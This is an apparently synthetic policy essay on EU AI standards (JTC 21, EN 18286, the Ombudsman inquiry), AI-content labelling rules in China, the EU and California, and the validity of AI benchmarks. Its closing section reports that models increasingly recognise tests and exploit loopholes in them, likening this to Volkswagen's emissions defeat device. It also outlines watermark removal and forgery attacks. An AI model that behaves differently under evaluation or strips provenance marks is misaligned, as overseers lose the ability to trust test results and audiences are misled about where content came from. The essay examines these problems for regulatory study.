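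EN 18286 has been in that category since October 2026. That same month, according to EUbusiness, the Commission proposed a regulation on standardisation that would create free online repositories for such standards. *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (Adach, 2026) lists uncertainty about the legal status of harmonised standards among the reasons for the reform. Free access lets a job applicant read the rule that a hiring tool had to meet, but it doesn't show who wrote the rule or what alternatives the committee rejected.

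### Two counts of the same committee

In January 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, published a count of JTC 21's members in which companies and consultancies were the majority. The group later complained that "a few large companies" dominated the work.

The committee ran its own survey two months later. Its task group on inclusiveness, led by the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), sent members a questionnaire about their nationality, gender, skills, the interests they represented and the time they spent. According to the European Commission, the results showed that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. The Commission did not give a breakdown or a response rate. The committee circulated the results internally in August. ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation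 Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) promised a synthesis in its next issue, but the November issue did not include one.

Both counts could be accurate. If 60 of a committee's 100 experts work for companies or consultancies, a count of the full membership puts business at 60%. If 30 of those 60 answer a questionnaire and 32 of the other 40 do, business makes up only 48% of the replies. Even if everyone answers, the categories can lower the share to 48% if 12 of the 60 are self-employed consultants who describe themselves as independent.

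The committee's online platform shows only which national standards body appointed each expert. Outsiders have to find each expert's employer elsewhere, and knowing a consultant's employer may not reveal which client is paying. Corporate Europe Observatory therefore wanted consultants to name their clients.

Even a perfect headcount would measure influence poorly. A company specialist who drafts clauses every day may shape a standard more than three campaigners who join a monthly call, and the national bodies cast the formal votes. If the committee published the answers about time spent, they would be more informative than another headcount.

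The Commission defended industry's involvement by saying that the work needs technical expertise and that companies are the main users of the standards. It had also told the campaigners that the number of civil society experts was exceptionally high for a standards committee. The need for expertise is a good reason to include companies, but not to withhold their names from the public.

### The Ombudsman's inquiry

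On 12 May 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory asked the Commission for the experts' affiliations and for the agendas and minutes of Working Group 2, which was then writing EN 18286. On 16 July it complained to Anjinho, whose office investigates maladministration by EU institutions. The Commission answered the request in August, saying it held no documents showing the affiliations and did not receive agendas or minutes directly. Five officials from its AI Office unit have access to the committee's folders on the online platform, but the Commission maintains that CEN and CENELEC hold those documents.

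Anjinho opened an inquiry on 26 September. She objected in particular to the Commission's earlier statement that it was "not responsible" for the content the standards bodies produce or how they produce it, which she found difficult to reconcile with the Court's rulings. The Commission replied on 12 February 2026 that the quotation was incomplete, and accepted that it had a central role before, during and after drafting. It had seven officials registered as observers in JTC 21. But it maintained that it could not interfere with technical content as long as a standard followed the proper procedure and met the law's requirements.

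The European Commission argued that a draft standard has no legal effect, and so is not part of EU law, until the Official Journal cites it. The Commission therefore held that the 2024 ruling does not apply to drafts or to supporting documents such as minutes. It concluded that it had to refuse disclosure because releasing the documents would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. The European Ombudsman, Anjinho, pointed out in a letter of 30 April, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, that the Court had ruled only on finished standards and had not decided whether the public interest might also justify releasing minutes and lists of participants.

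The Commission has a strong case about the status of drafts, but its reasoning would also allow the minutes that could explain the wording of EN 18286 to stay secret indefinitely, even though the standard became part of EU law in October 2026. The public enquiry doesn't make up for this secrecy, because the draft doesn't show which compromises the committee has already made, or for whom.

Corporate Europe Observatory also wanted rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission replied that such a rule would exclude companies that make AI systems and deprive the committee of expertise it needs. That is a strong objection to banning conflicts of interest, but not to requiring people to disclose them. On disclosure, the Commission said only that somebody would have to assess the effect on CEN and CENELEC's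 business model. KAN (2025), the German commission for occupational safety and standardisation, supported more transparency about everyone who helps develop standards.

Anjinho closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026. She found no maladministration, according to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). She thought the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, reviewed the substance of standards before approving them and was working to increase civil society's participation. She still encouraged it to use the means it had to make the standards bodies more open, and made several suggestions. The European Ombudsman announced the request two days later.

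The Ombudsman's finding clears only the Commission, because she has no authority over private bodies such as CEN and CENELEC. It leaves open whether the membership of JTC 21 is balanced. The Commission has some leverage over the standards bodies because it helps to fund them and writes the requests they work under. The current request obliges them to report on how they have ensured "appropriate representation and effective participation". It expires in February 2027, and the next one could also ask them to publish affiliations, although they would be free to refuse the request.

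### What it costs to take part

The EU pays four organisations to represent interests that might otherwise be missing from standards committees.

| Organisation | Represents | Average EU funding per year | Part in JTC 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SBS | Small businesses | €1.65 million | Leads Working Group 2 |
| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million | Has experts in every working group |
| ECOS | Environmental groups | €833,000 | Mostly follows the work |
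| ETUC | Trade unions | €366,000 | Leads the task group on inclusiveness |

These sums cover all their work on standards, not just AI. A Commission evaluation in 2025 found that EU funding offset most of the organisations' costs. They still struggled with the long process, the standards bodies' rules and a shortage of people who understood standardisation. International work is harder for them to take part in. ETUC reported that none of the contributors to the inclusiveness newsletter could attend in person when SC 42 met in Sydney in October 2025. This matters in Europe because ISO leads the work on some of the standards meant for the AI Act, including the one on logging.

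None of the four represents academics. A university researcher can join JTC 21 through a national standards body, and the survey confirms that some academics have. But the Commission's summary groups academics with officials, campaigners and independents, and an "academic" could be a lawyer or an ethicist rather than someone who tests AI models. The summary therefore doesn't show people outside the committee how many safety researchers take part.

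The main burden on a researcher is probably time. Half a day a week on EN 18286 throughout its 41 months would add up to about 89 working days. The average StandICT grant of about €8,000 would come to about €90 a day, before travel expenses.

Confidentiality rules also disadvantage people whose careers depend on publishing. Under CEN and CENELEC's rules, working documents should not leave the bodies involved, so a researcher who finds a flaw in a draft test method cannot publish the draft with a critique. Participants also need permission to reveal who said what, unless it appears in the official minutes. Contributors assign the rights to exploit their text to the standards bodies, and may keep using their own contributions only if this does not harm the exploitation of the joint work. A company's employee gives up much less, because the employer pays for the time and benefits from knowing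 early what the standard will require.

Some researchers never consider taking part. CEN and CENELEC (2025) named a lack of awareness and knowledge of the system as one of the biggest barriers, and CEN has joined an EU-funded project to teach standardisation in universities. In April 2025, SC 42's members discussed a Canadian proposal to make joining easier, then surveyed national bodies on how they recruit and keep new members. Training would help researchers with unfamiliar procedures but would not fund the 89 days.

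KAN wants affected groups to take part free of charge and societal stakeholders to have stronger voting rights. The Commission's October 2026 proposal would strengthen the duty of standards bodies to ensure effective participation by small companies, civil society, academia and public authorities. Small-business groups think it does too little for their members, according to SBS's *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026). Academics' participation will depend heavily on whether the duty comes with funding for their time.

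### Whether wider participation slows the work

More participants mean more objections, and a committee that works by consensus has to deal with them. When JTC 21 circulated a draft of EN 18286 among its members in 2025, it received more than 1,100 comments. Spending five minutes on each would take about 92 hours. The draft on risk management received more than 1,300 comments.

Yet the same working group handled both drafts under the same SBS leadership, and only one moved quickly. ETUC reported in September 2025 that the group was still working through comments on EN 18286, and on 14 October the group agreed on the text unanimously. In November, according to ETUC, it was still dealing with requests to reconsider parts of the risk management draft. The number of comments on the two drafts differed by less than a fifth, which can hardly explain the difference in speed. Risk management raises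 harder questions about which harms count and how much risk is acceptable, and a smaller committee would have faced them too.

The work on trustworthiness also suggests that campaigners were not the main cause of delay. In 2025 the committee split that draft because some subjects had progressed further than others. Human oversight, transparency and logging, on which the committee expected contributions from civil society organisations, among others, were ahead of the more technical subjects of accuracy and robustness. This doesn't show that campaigners speed up a standard, since settled test methods matter more for robustness than for transparency.

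This evidence covers only a few drafts, and JTC 21 has not published who sent which comments. Companies may have sent most of them. Measuring the effect properly would require comparing many committees, using records of who objected to what and how long each objection took to resolve.

The need for consensus may slow drafting more than the number of people consulted. The Code of Practice, which did not need consensus, took nine months with nearly 1,000 participants. JTC 21 could not work that way without giving up consensus, which is part of what makes a standard legitimate. CEN and CENELEC instead reduced the number of people involved in drafting by setting up small drafting groups in October 2025. After experts objected, JTC 21's chair took their concerns into account in a plan for carrying out the change.

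The Commission evidently believes that standards can be developed faster and with broad participation. It estimates that its proposed regulation, which also strengthens the duties on participation, would cut the average time for developing a European standard from six years to four. The time savings would come from firmer deadlines, interim documents and help from other standards organisations. ANEC supports timely standards but warns that faster procedures must not weaken inclusiveness or transparency. EN 18286 is encouraging because a group led by a small-business organisation finished it in well under four years, but it had unusual political attention and a comparatively easy subject.

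## Labelling AI-generated content in China, the EU and California, 2023 to 2026

In early 2025 China issued a compulsory standard for labelling AI-generated content and the rules that rely on it, within two weeks of each other. Both took effect six months later. The EU and California had passed laws on labelling in 2024 but left much of the technical detail for later. More than two years after the EU's AI Act became law, JTC 21 is still drafting most of its standards.

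### Visible labels, signed metadata and watermarks

A visible label is a notice, such as "AI-generated" in the corner of a picture, that people can read without software. However, anyone can crop it out.

Metadata is information that a file carries alongside its content. The main specification for signed metadata comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. A program that follows it computes a short digital fingerprint of a picture, adds a statement about how the picture was made, and signs both with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If someone alters the picture, the fingerprint no longer matches. Signed metadata is therefore hard to forge, but it is easy to remove, because a screenshot of the picture carries none of it. Text copied from a chat window has no metadata either.

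A watermark is a hidden pattern in the content itself, so it can survive a screenshot or a copy and paste. In text, the pattern is in the choice of words.

### Detecting a text watermark

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) described a watermarking method that many later researchers built on. Before the model chooses each token, a program uses the previous token to pick a random part of the vocabulary, the "green list", and raises the scores of the tokens on it. In a typical setting, this multiplies their odds by about 7.4. If two tokens are equally likely and only one is green, its probability rises from 50% to 88%. A token that is not on the list but was 99.9% likely stays more than 99% likely, so the watermark hardly affects choices where only one token fits.

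The detector needs the rule that generates the lists, but not the model. It recreates the green list at each position and counts the green tokens. If the list covers a share γ of the vocabulary, a person who doesn't know the rule will use green tokens about that often. For a text with T tokens, of which G are green, the detector computes

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ)).

This is the number of green tokens above the expected number, divided by the standard deviation that chance would produce. In one of the researchers' examples, the list covers a quarter of the vocabulary, and a passage of 36 tokens contains 28 green ones instead of the expected 9:

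z = (28 − 9) / √(36 × 0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 7.3.

Chance would produce a score that high less than once in a trillion passages.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggested a threshold of z = 4, which in theory wrongly flags about 3 in 100,000 human texts. At that rate, a university that checked 50,000 human-written essays would expect to wrongly flag one or two, and a platform that checked 10 million human posts a day would expect to wrongly flag about 300 a day.

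Short texts are harder to identify. In an experiment with a green list that covered half the vocabulary, about 80% of the model's tokens were green. At that rate, a 20-token sentence scores 2.7, which is below the detection threshold, while a 200-token passage scores 8.5. If a person rewrites half of the longer passage, its expected score falls to 4.2, barely above the threshold.

### Errors, removal and forgery

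The same experiment detected 98.4% of 200-token passages. Most of the misses were passages in which the model had little choice of words, for example because it was repeating memorised text. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms, but as *BiMark* (2025) explains, the number of missed texts also depends on how predictable the writing is. Watermarked computer code is hard to detect for this reason. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports that the z-test flags more human text than theory predicts, and proposes an exact test instead.

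The largest published trial tested SynthID-Text, a watermarking method that Google DeepMind described in *Nature* in 2024. The model proposes several candidate words and picks one through a tournament whose results depend on a secret key and the preceding words. DeepMind watermarked part of the traffic of its chatbot Gemini, covering nearly 20 million responses. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) reports that users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings did not differ significantly from those for unmarked text. The trial is good evidence that a company can watermark text at scale without annoying its users, but ratings do not measure how much of the watermark survives after people edit the text.

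The watermark often remains detectable after light editing. Kirchenbauer and colleagues calculated that, with a strict version of the method that never uses red tokens, a 1,000-token text would still score 6.3 after an attacker who knew the green lists changed 200 tokens in the most damaging way possible. Thorough paraphrasing does more damage. In a 2023 follow-up study, Kirchenbauer and colleagues needed about 800 tokens on average to detect the watermark after people had heavily paraphrased the text.

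A determined attacker can probably always remove a watermark. *Watermarks in the Sand* (Hanlin Zhang and colleagues, 2023) proved that, under certain assumptions, no watermark can withstand an attacker who can make small random changes to a text and judge whether it is still good. The attacker keeps the good versions and repeats the process until the watermark is gone. Another language model can both make the changes and judge the results. This matters for organised disinformation, but much less for a student who copies an answer without thinking about watermarks.

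Attackers can also forge watermarks. In 2024 Nikola Jovanović and colleagues showed that an attacker could learn enough about several watermarks for less than $50 to imitate or remove them, with an average success rate above 80%. A detected watermark is therefore evidence, but not proof, of where a text came from.

Outsiders may not be able to tell whether a company uses a watermark. In *Watermark Claims Under Test*, Desyatirikov (2026) applied a published test to a Claude model that Anthropic had said was watermarked. Ten versions of the test found nothing, although the test did detect a known watermark in a smaller model. A redesigned test found a pattern in Claude's word choices, but the model refused 44% of the requests, in a way that broke the experiment's preset rules. An unmarked model from another developer also produced a pattern of similar size. Desyatirikov judged the result inconclusive.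 A regulator who wants to check compliance therefore needs the company's key or access to its detector.

### China's pairing of rules and standards

China first combined broad rules with a technical document when it regulated generative AI. Interim rules that took effect in August 2023 required companies offering generative AI services to the public to use lawful training data and prevent illegal output, but did not specify tests. In February 2024 TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, published *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*. Under it, a provider should reject a data source if more than 5% of its content is illegal or harmful. The provider should also test its model with at least 1,000 questions and get acceptable answers to at least 90% of them.

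The document was formally guidance, but companies used it to prepare for the security assessments they had to pass before launching a public service. In April 2025 the authorities issued a national standard based on it, which took effect in November. Companies and regulators had more than a year to try out the requirements first. The figures are much more precise than anything in EN 18286, but they also support censorship, because the answers counted as unacceptable include political content that the government bans.

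China's regulations on "deep synthesis", which covers deepfakes and similar content, began requiring labels in January 2023, and TC260 published a guide to labelling that August. In September 2024 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, proposed more detailed measures. A draft standard to implement them also went to public consultation, according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *China's proposed AI labelling regulations*.

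The translation in Geopolitechs' *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling* dates the standard, GB 45438-2025, to 28 February 2025. The Cyberspace Administration and three other agencies issued the measures on 14 March. Loeb & Loeb's *China's AI-Labeling Measures and Mandatory National Standards Take Effect September 1* (2025) attributes the standard to TC260 and the state market regulator. Because the state controls both the rules and the standard, it could give them the same starting date. Unlike a European harmonised standard, GB 45438-2025 is itself compulsory, so companies cannot choose another way to comply.

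The standard requires the letters of a label on a picture to be at least 5% of the length of the picture's shortest side in height. A label at the start of a video must stay on screen for at least two seconds. Audio can carry a spoken notice or a rhythm that spells "AI" in Morse code. Files must also contain metadata that identifies the provider and gives the content a unique code, according to SESEC, an office that follows Chinese standards for European organisations.

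Platforms that distribute content must check for this metadata and, if they find it, label the content as AI-generated. If there is no metadata but the user declares that the content came from AI, they label it as possibly AI-generated. If they find only other traces of AI, they label it as suspected. The measures encourage watermarks but do not require them, and the standard largely leaves it to the provider to protect the metadata against tampering.

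### Article 50 of the AI Act and its code

Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires providers to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable way. Their methods must be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable" as far as technically feasible. Other parts of Article 50 require organisations that use AI to disclose deepfakes. These organisations must also disclose AI-written text on matters of public interest, unless someone has reviewed it and taken editorial responsibility.

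Drafting of a code to explain these duties began in November 2025, after the Act had become law. Six independent experts led the work, and the computer scientists Kalina Bontcheva, Dino Pedreschi and Christian Riess handled the part on marking. That December, the European Commission (2025) published the first draft, which drew on 187 written submissions, and asked for advice on how to mark very short text and software code. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) came out on 10 June, less than eight weeks before Article 50 began to apply.

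The drafters accepted the research's main conclusion that in most cases no single technique meets all four legal requirements. Companies that sign the Code must therefore normally use both signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark. Ordinary text can't carry metadata, so a watermark is enough, and it is compulsory above 200 tokens even though it is less reliable in text of that length than in very long text. Signatories must also provide a free detector. They may limit the part that checks ordinary text to verified experts, such as regulators, journalists and researchers, because its results could mislead the public.

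The IPTC (2026), which sets technical standards for the news media, says that only C2PA meets the Code's criteria for metadata, although the Code does not name it. Watermarks had no equivalent specification. Signatories must test whether their marks survive cropping, screenshots, paraphrasing and repeated translation, but the Code sets no maximum error rate. Signatories may use their own benchmarks until recognised ones exist. They have until 2 February 2027 to make their detectors work together, so that a journalist does not have to try each one in turn.

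Slaughter and May's *Transparency of AI-generated content* (2026) points out that the first draft imposed duties on companies that supply models for others to build on. The final version only encourages them to add watermarks, because Article 50 applies to AI systems, not models. This leaves a gap for open-weight models, which anyone can download and often modify to remove the watermarking code.

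### California's AI Transparency Act

California passed its AI Transparency Act in September 2024. Providers of generative AI systems with more than a million monthly users must put a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio, offer users a visible one, and supply a free detection tool. The hidden disclosure must name the provider and the system and, to the extent feasible, be very difficult to remove. Each violation carries a penalty of $5,000 a day. TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative* explains that the act does not require providers to mark text. Of the marking techniques, text marking has the weakest evidence behind it.

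California originally required providers to comply from 1 January 2026. The *California AI Transparency Act* (2025), an amending law also known as AB 853, moved the date to 2 August 2026, the same day as the EU's deadline. According to the National Law Review, the change was meant to align the two timetables.

California also influenced the European rules. In a statement published in the Office of Senator Josh Becker's *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026), the three experts who led the European work on marking said the California act had been "instrumental" in helping them define and negotiate their rules. The senator's office was promoting its own law, but the experts had no obvious reason to exaggerate.

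From January 2027, large online platforms in California must detect provenance data that follows "widely adopted specifications" from "an established standards-setting body", according to CalMatters' summary of AB 853. This wording allows the requirement to cover new specifications without an amendment to the act. C2PA's specification would be the obvious candidate, but it is arguable whether an industry coalition counts as an established standards-setting body. Requirements for cameras and other recording devices begin in 2028. Becker has proposed another bill, SB 1000, to bring the act closer to emerging international standards.

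### How the three approaches compare

| | China | EU | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the technical detail | State standards committee and market regulator | Independent experts, after public consultation | The legislature, with references to industry specifications |
| Legal force of that detail | Compulsory | Voluntary code under a binding law | Compulsory |
| Ordinary text | Visible label | Watermark above 200 tokens | No duty to mark |
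| Images, video and audio | Visible label and metadata | Signed metadata and watermark; visible label for deepfakes | Hidden disclosure; visible one optional for the user |
| Detailed duties apply from | September 2025 | August 2026; December 2026 for systems already on the market | August 2026, with more in 2027 and 2028 |

The evidence on compliance consists mostly of companies' own descriptions and of promises, such as signatures to the Code in Europe. According to the European Commission (2026), 266 organisations had signed it by 18 November 2026, 103 of them for the part on marking. The signatories include Meta, which had refused to sign the 2025 code for general-purpose models, but not xAI or the image company Midjourney.

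Anthropic adopted a version of SynthID-Text in August 2026 to comply with the Act. It applied the watermark worldwide because it had no lasting way to limit marking to Europe. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists 19 models with text watermarks. For six older ones, the watermark may be unreliable if a developer changes certain settings, such as how random the model's choices are. Anthropic's text detector is still open only to selected organisations.

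Major Chinese platforms, including WeChat and Douyin, introduced labelling functions when the rules took effect. This shows that platforms responded, but not how much AI-generated content still circulates without a label. Researchers could estimate this by posting thousands of known AI-generated items in China, the EU and California and counting how many are labelled. They could also post human-made items to measure how often these are wrongly labelled as AI-generated.

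### Whether speed cost China consultation or quality

China developed its labelling rules more slowly than the 2025 dates suggest. Inside Privacy's *China Releases New Labeling Requirements for AI-Generated Content* explains that the measures implement labelling duties from earlier regulations. China took almost 32 months to get from the deep synthesis rules to detailed, compulsory labelling. The EU took 24 months from the Act's entry into force to the start of the marking duty, and California took about 23 months from passing its law. China looks faster mainly because it finished earlier, and because the final draft measures took only six months to become law.

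China gave the public a month to comment on its draft measures. Europe consulted more extensively. Its drafters published two drafts, held workshops and received detailed criticism. WITNESS (2026), a human rights group that works with video, complained that the second draft's section on signed metadata did not deal with privacy. The final version of that section discourages companies from including private information. Other groups may have asked for this too, but the change shows that a second round of comments can affect the final text. WITNESS also wanted stronger requirements for open-weight models, which it did not get.

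The Chinese standard is precise enough for engineers to follow without guessing. A laboratory can measure whether a label's letters reach 5% of the length of a picture's shortest side, whereas two laboratories could disagree about whether a European watermark is "robust". Geopolitechs welcomed the Chinese standard as a move from broad rules to more precise ones. But much of that precision comes from choosing techniques that are easier to specify, such as visible labels and ordinary metadata. These are also easy to remove, which is why the European drafters required watermarks despite the lack of agreed tests.

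The weakest part of the Chinese system is the label for suspected AI content, because it requires platforms to detect AI content that carries no mark. The European drafters judged the methods for doing this too immature to meet the Act's requirements, made them optional and allowed companies to restrict the results to experts. In China, a platform may put a public warning on a genuine photograph if its software wrongly classifies the picture as AI-generated.

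## Legal duties to test, and what tests can show, 2021 to 2026

European law requires "robust" watermarks, although there is no agreed test of robustness. It also set similar requirements for AI systems and models as a whole before there were agreed ways to test them. Researchers have since tried to turn the legal wording into tests, and have found serious problems with many existing tests.

### Duties without a settled method

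The Commission's 2021 draft required high-risk systems to be accurate and robust, and Article 15 of the final Act requires an "appropriate level" of both. Legislators knew that good measures were missing, since the same article requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks. Since August 2025, Article 55 has required providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate them "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". No European standard sets out such protocols, so providers largely choose their own.

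*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) lists other parts of the Act that rely on benchmarks. For example, the Commission can use them to decide whether a model has "high-impact capabilities", and the Act's scientific panel is supposed to help develop benchmarks.

Reuel, Soder and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, compared policy documents from the EU, the United States and China with what researchers could do at the time. Many of the techniques the documents relied on were immature or did not exist. The AI Act told providers to reduce bias in their data, but researchers had no generally accepted definition of fairness. European and American rules depended on training compute, but governments had no way to verify whether someone was training a large model. All three governments wanted companies to assess risks, but many of those risks had no evaluations,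 and researchers doubted that the existing evaluations for others measured the right thing.

The paper uses selected examples, so it can't show what share of legal duties lacks a method. Reuel and colleagues wanted research on the gaps and more technical experts inside government, because badly designed rules could burden researchers and favour large companies without making anyone safer. They did not conclude that governments should stop regulating.

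### Turning the Act into benchmarks

In *COMPL-AI Framework* (2024), Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues tried to turn the Act into tests that a developer could run. They started from six ethical principles in the Act's recitals, such as transparency and technical robustness, and searched the articles for the requirements under each. They then matched the requirements with published benchmarks where they could.

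The robustness test used MMLU, a large collection of exam questions, and measured how much a model's performance fell when the questions were misspelled, reworded or put into a different dialect. Another test used 74 yes-or-no questions, some deliberately misleading, to check whether a model would identify itself as an AI. Up to 23 benchmarks were run on 12 models, and every result was converted to a score between 0 and 1.

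GPT-4 Turbo had the highest overall score, 0.84, and two small models shared the lowest, 0.72. No model scored above 0.68 on diversity, non-discrimination and fairness. The overall scores are hard to interpret legally because they are simple averages. Mistral-7B, one of the two small models, reached 0.72 despite scoring 0.40 on robustness, because it scored 0.99 on privacy and 0.98 on social and environmental well-being. Guldimann and colleagues weighted the principles equally because the Act does not rank them. But the Act does not let a company offset a breach with good results elsewhere, and it sets no pass mark for any of the scores.

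Some of the most informative results were the same for every model. All 12 scored a perfect 1 on protecting personal data because the benchmark failed to detect memorised data in any of them, so a regulator who took that score at face value would conclude that the whole industry complied. They also all scored 0 on marking their output, because none came with a watermark.

Guldimann and colleagues found no adequate test for explainability. For the related duty to make output interpretable, they measured whether a model's confidence matched its accuracy. Answers given with 80% confidence, for example, should be right about 80% of the time. This measure would help a recruiter decide when to distrust a hiring tool, but it would not explain why the tool rejected someone.

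### What popular benchmarks leave out

In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) took 194,955 questions from six benchmarks and checked which of the dangerous abilities and tendencies in the EU's Code of Practice each question tested. There were too many questions to classify by hand, so they used a language model. Human experts first classified a sample of 597 questions, and the researchers chose the model that agreed with them best. Its agreement with the experts, corrected for chance, was 0.75 for abilities and 0.82 for tendencies, where 1 is perfect.

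| Risk in the Code | Questions linked to it | Share of all questions | Questions on the central abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 171,846 | 88.2% | 642 on manipulating, persuading or deceiving people |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 3,396 | 1.7% | 17 on knowledge of such weapons |
| Cyberattacks | 1,595 | 0.8% | 31 on hacking |
| Loss of control | 844 | 0.4% | 5 on autonomy, none on evading human oversight |

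The 88.2% for manipulation is misleading because most of those questions test whether a model gets facts wrong or shows bias. Of the 844 questions on loss of control, 813 concern conflict with human values, and most of these come from philosophy exams. A model can pass an ethics exam and still act badly. No question tests whether a model can copy itself or carry out AI research.

The result is strong evidence that a company cannot meet its duties by reporting scores on popular benchmarks, but weaker evidence that tests for the missing risks do not exist. Prandi and colleagues left SecureBio, a test of biological knowledge, out of the six, although they found that OpenAI and Anthropic both used it. They also left out coding benchmarks, and companies run unpublished weapons tests.

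The check against human experts also provides little evidence about rare subjects. If the collection contained 300 questions on weapons, a proportional sample of 597 would include about one of them. The judge could therefore have missed many such questions and still agreed well with the experts overall. Even if it missed nine out of ten, though, weapons would account for fewer than 200 of almost 195,000 questions.

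### Whether a benchmark measures what it claims to

A benchmark has construct validity if its score is good evidence about the quality it is supposed to measure. The test of the hiring tool counts how often the tool rejects people whom experienced recruiters judged suitable. If those recruiters underestimate applicants from group B, a tool that copies their judgement will score perfectly and still treat group B unfairly. A larger sample would not solve this, because the test would still define a suitable applicant by the recruiters' judgement.

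In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined how well benchmarks for language models deal with such problems. They searched 46,114 papers from leading conferences, mostly in machine learning and language processing, and narrowed them to 445 that introduced a benchmark. Twenty-nine experts then answered the same set of questions about each.

Most of the papers (78.2%) defined what they meant to measure. But almost half of those definitions were contested, especially in work on alignment, where terms such as "harmlessness" have no agreed meaning. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Just over half of the papers gave any evidence that their benchmark was valid.

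Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. Without these, a regulator comparing two scores can't tell whether the difference is due to chance.

Reusing old material can also hide a model's weaknesses. More than a quarter of the benchmarks relied at least partly on easily available data. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam whose numbers were chosen to be easy to work with because students take it without calculators. A model may do well on that exam but fail on larger numbers.

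Reviewers agreed only moderately on 46 papers that two of them read independently, so the exact percentages could shift. The sample also ends in 2024 and omits tests that companies never published. But the problems are widespread enough that a regulator cannot assume a benchmark is valid just because a leading conference accepted it.

Eriksson and colleagues at the Commission's Joint Research Centre reached a similar conclusion from about 100 publications that criticised benchmarks. They found the publications by following references from well-known critiques, and they mostly excluded papers that proposed new benchmarks. Their review is therefore a good catalogue of the problems benchmarks can have, but it cannot show how common those problems are.

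One problem they describe is "safetywashing". Scores on many safety benchmarks rise with a model's general ability, so a company can appear to have made a model safer when it has only made it more capable. Another problem is training models on test data. Prandi and colleagues note that OpenAI included data from two mathematics benchmarks when it trained GPT-4.

The European Commission's *AI benchmarking* (2025), a summary of the review, says policymakers should help assess which benchmarks can be trusted. Its conditions include clear documentation, well-defined tasks and regular updates. When the summary appeared, the Act's duties to evaluate general-purpose models had been in effect for five weeks, and the Commission still had no list of benchmarks that met these conditions.

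### One correct answer or sixteen

Laws that mention accuracy rarely say whether a model must be right on a single attempt or every time. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, showed how much this choice matters. The researchers, all at Google, wrote 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four, each testing the same skill with small changes, such as different names or a different layout.

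The researchers asked each model every question six times. If a model answers a question correctly c times out of six, its ordinary score is c/6. The chance that four answers drawn from those six are all correct is

C(c,4) / C(6,4),

where C(a,b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Multiplying this figure for the four questions in a family gives the chance of 16 correct answers out of 16.

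Suppose a model answers each of the four questions in a family six times, and five of the six answers to each question are right. Its ordinary score is 83%. If four answers to each question are drawn at random, the chance that all four are right is 5/15, or 33%, for one question, and the chance that all 16 are right is 0.33^4, or about 1%. A test that counted any success would give the model 100%, because at least one of the 16 answers is certain to be right.

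| Model | Correct on a single try | At least one of 16 correct | All 16 correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 100% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 100% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 100% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 99.3% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 98.8% | 18.6% |

Claude Opus 5.5 is less than 7 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra when each model gets one attempt at a question, but 29 points behind when all 16 attempts must be correct. About half of the failures under the stricter rule came from questions that a model got wrong every time, and the other half from questions it got right only some of the time.

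Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model in an earlier group had got wrong, so these figures do not estimate how often models fail on everyday questions. They also tested people on just one question from each family. Individual people answered 90.8% of those correctly, but nobody knows how many would have answered 16 in a row correctly.

Scoring also involves judgement. Kelly and colleagues counted a refusal as a failure, which lowered Claude Opus 5.5's score by more than 4 points. That makes sense for questions about coffee mugs, but in a test on weapons a refusal is usually the right response. A legal duty to be "accurate" or "reliable" needs a rule for scoring refusals before two laboratories can produce the same score.

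Repeated tests of the hiring tool would show whether it wrongly rejects the same 90 people from group B each time or a different 90. If the errors were independent, the seller could run the tool twice and reject only people who failed both times. This would cut the rate of wrongful rejections from 9% to about 0.8%, but it would also let through more unsuitable applicants. If the tool rejects the same people every time, running it again doesn't help, and the seller has to find the cause.

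### Models that recognise a test

Passing a test is useful evidence only if the model behaves the same way afterwards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that more than 100 experts helped to guide, found that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in tests. Developers could therefore miss dangerous abilities before release.

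Product regulators have faced a similar problem. In 2015 American regulators revealed that software in Volkswagen's diesel cars recognised emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software deliberately, but an AI model might learn to recognise tests during training without anyone intending it. Its developer could then honestly report a good test result that showed little about how the model behaves in use.

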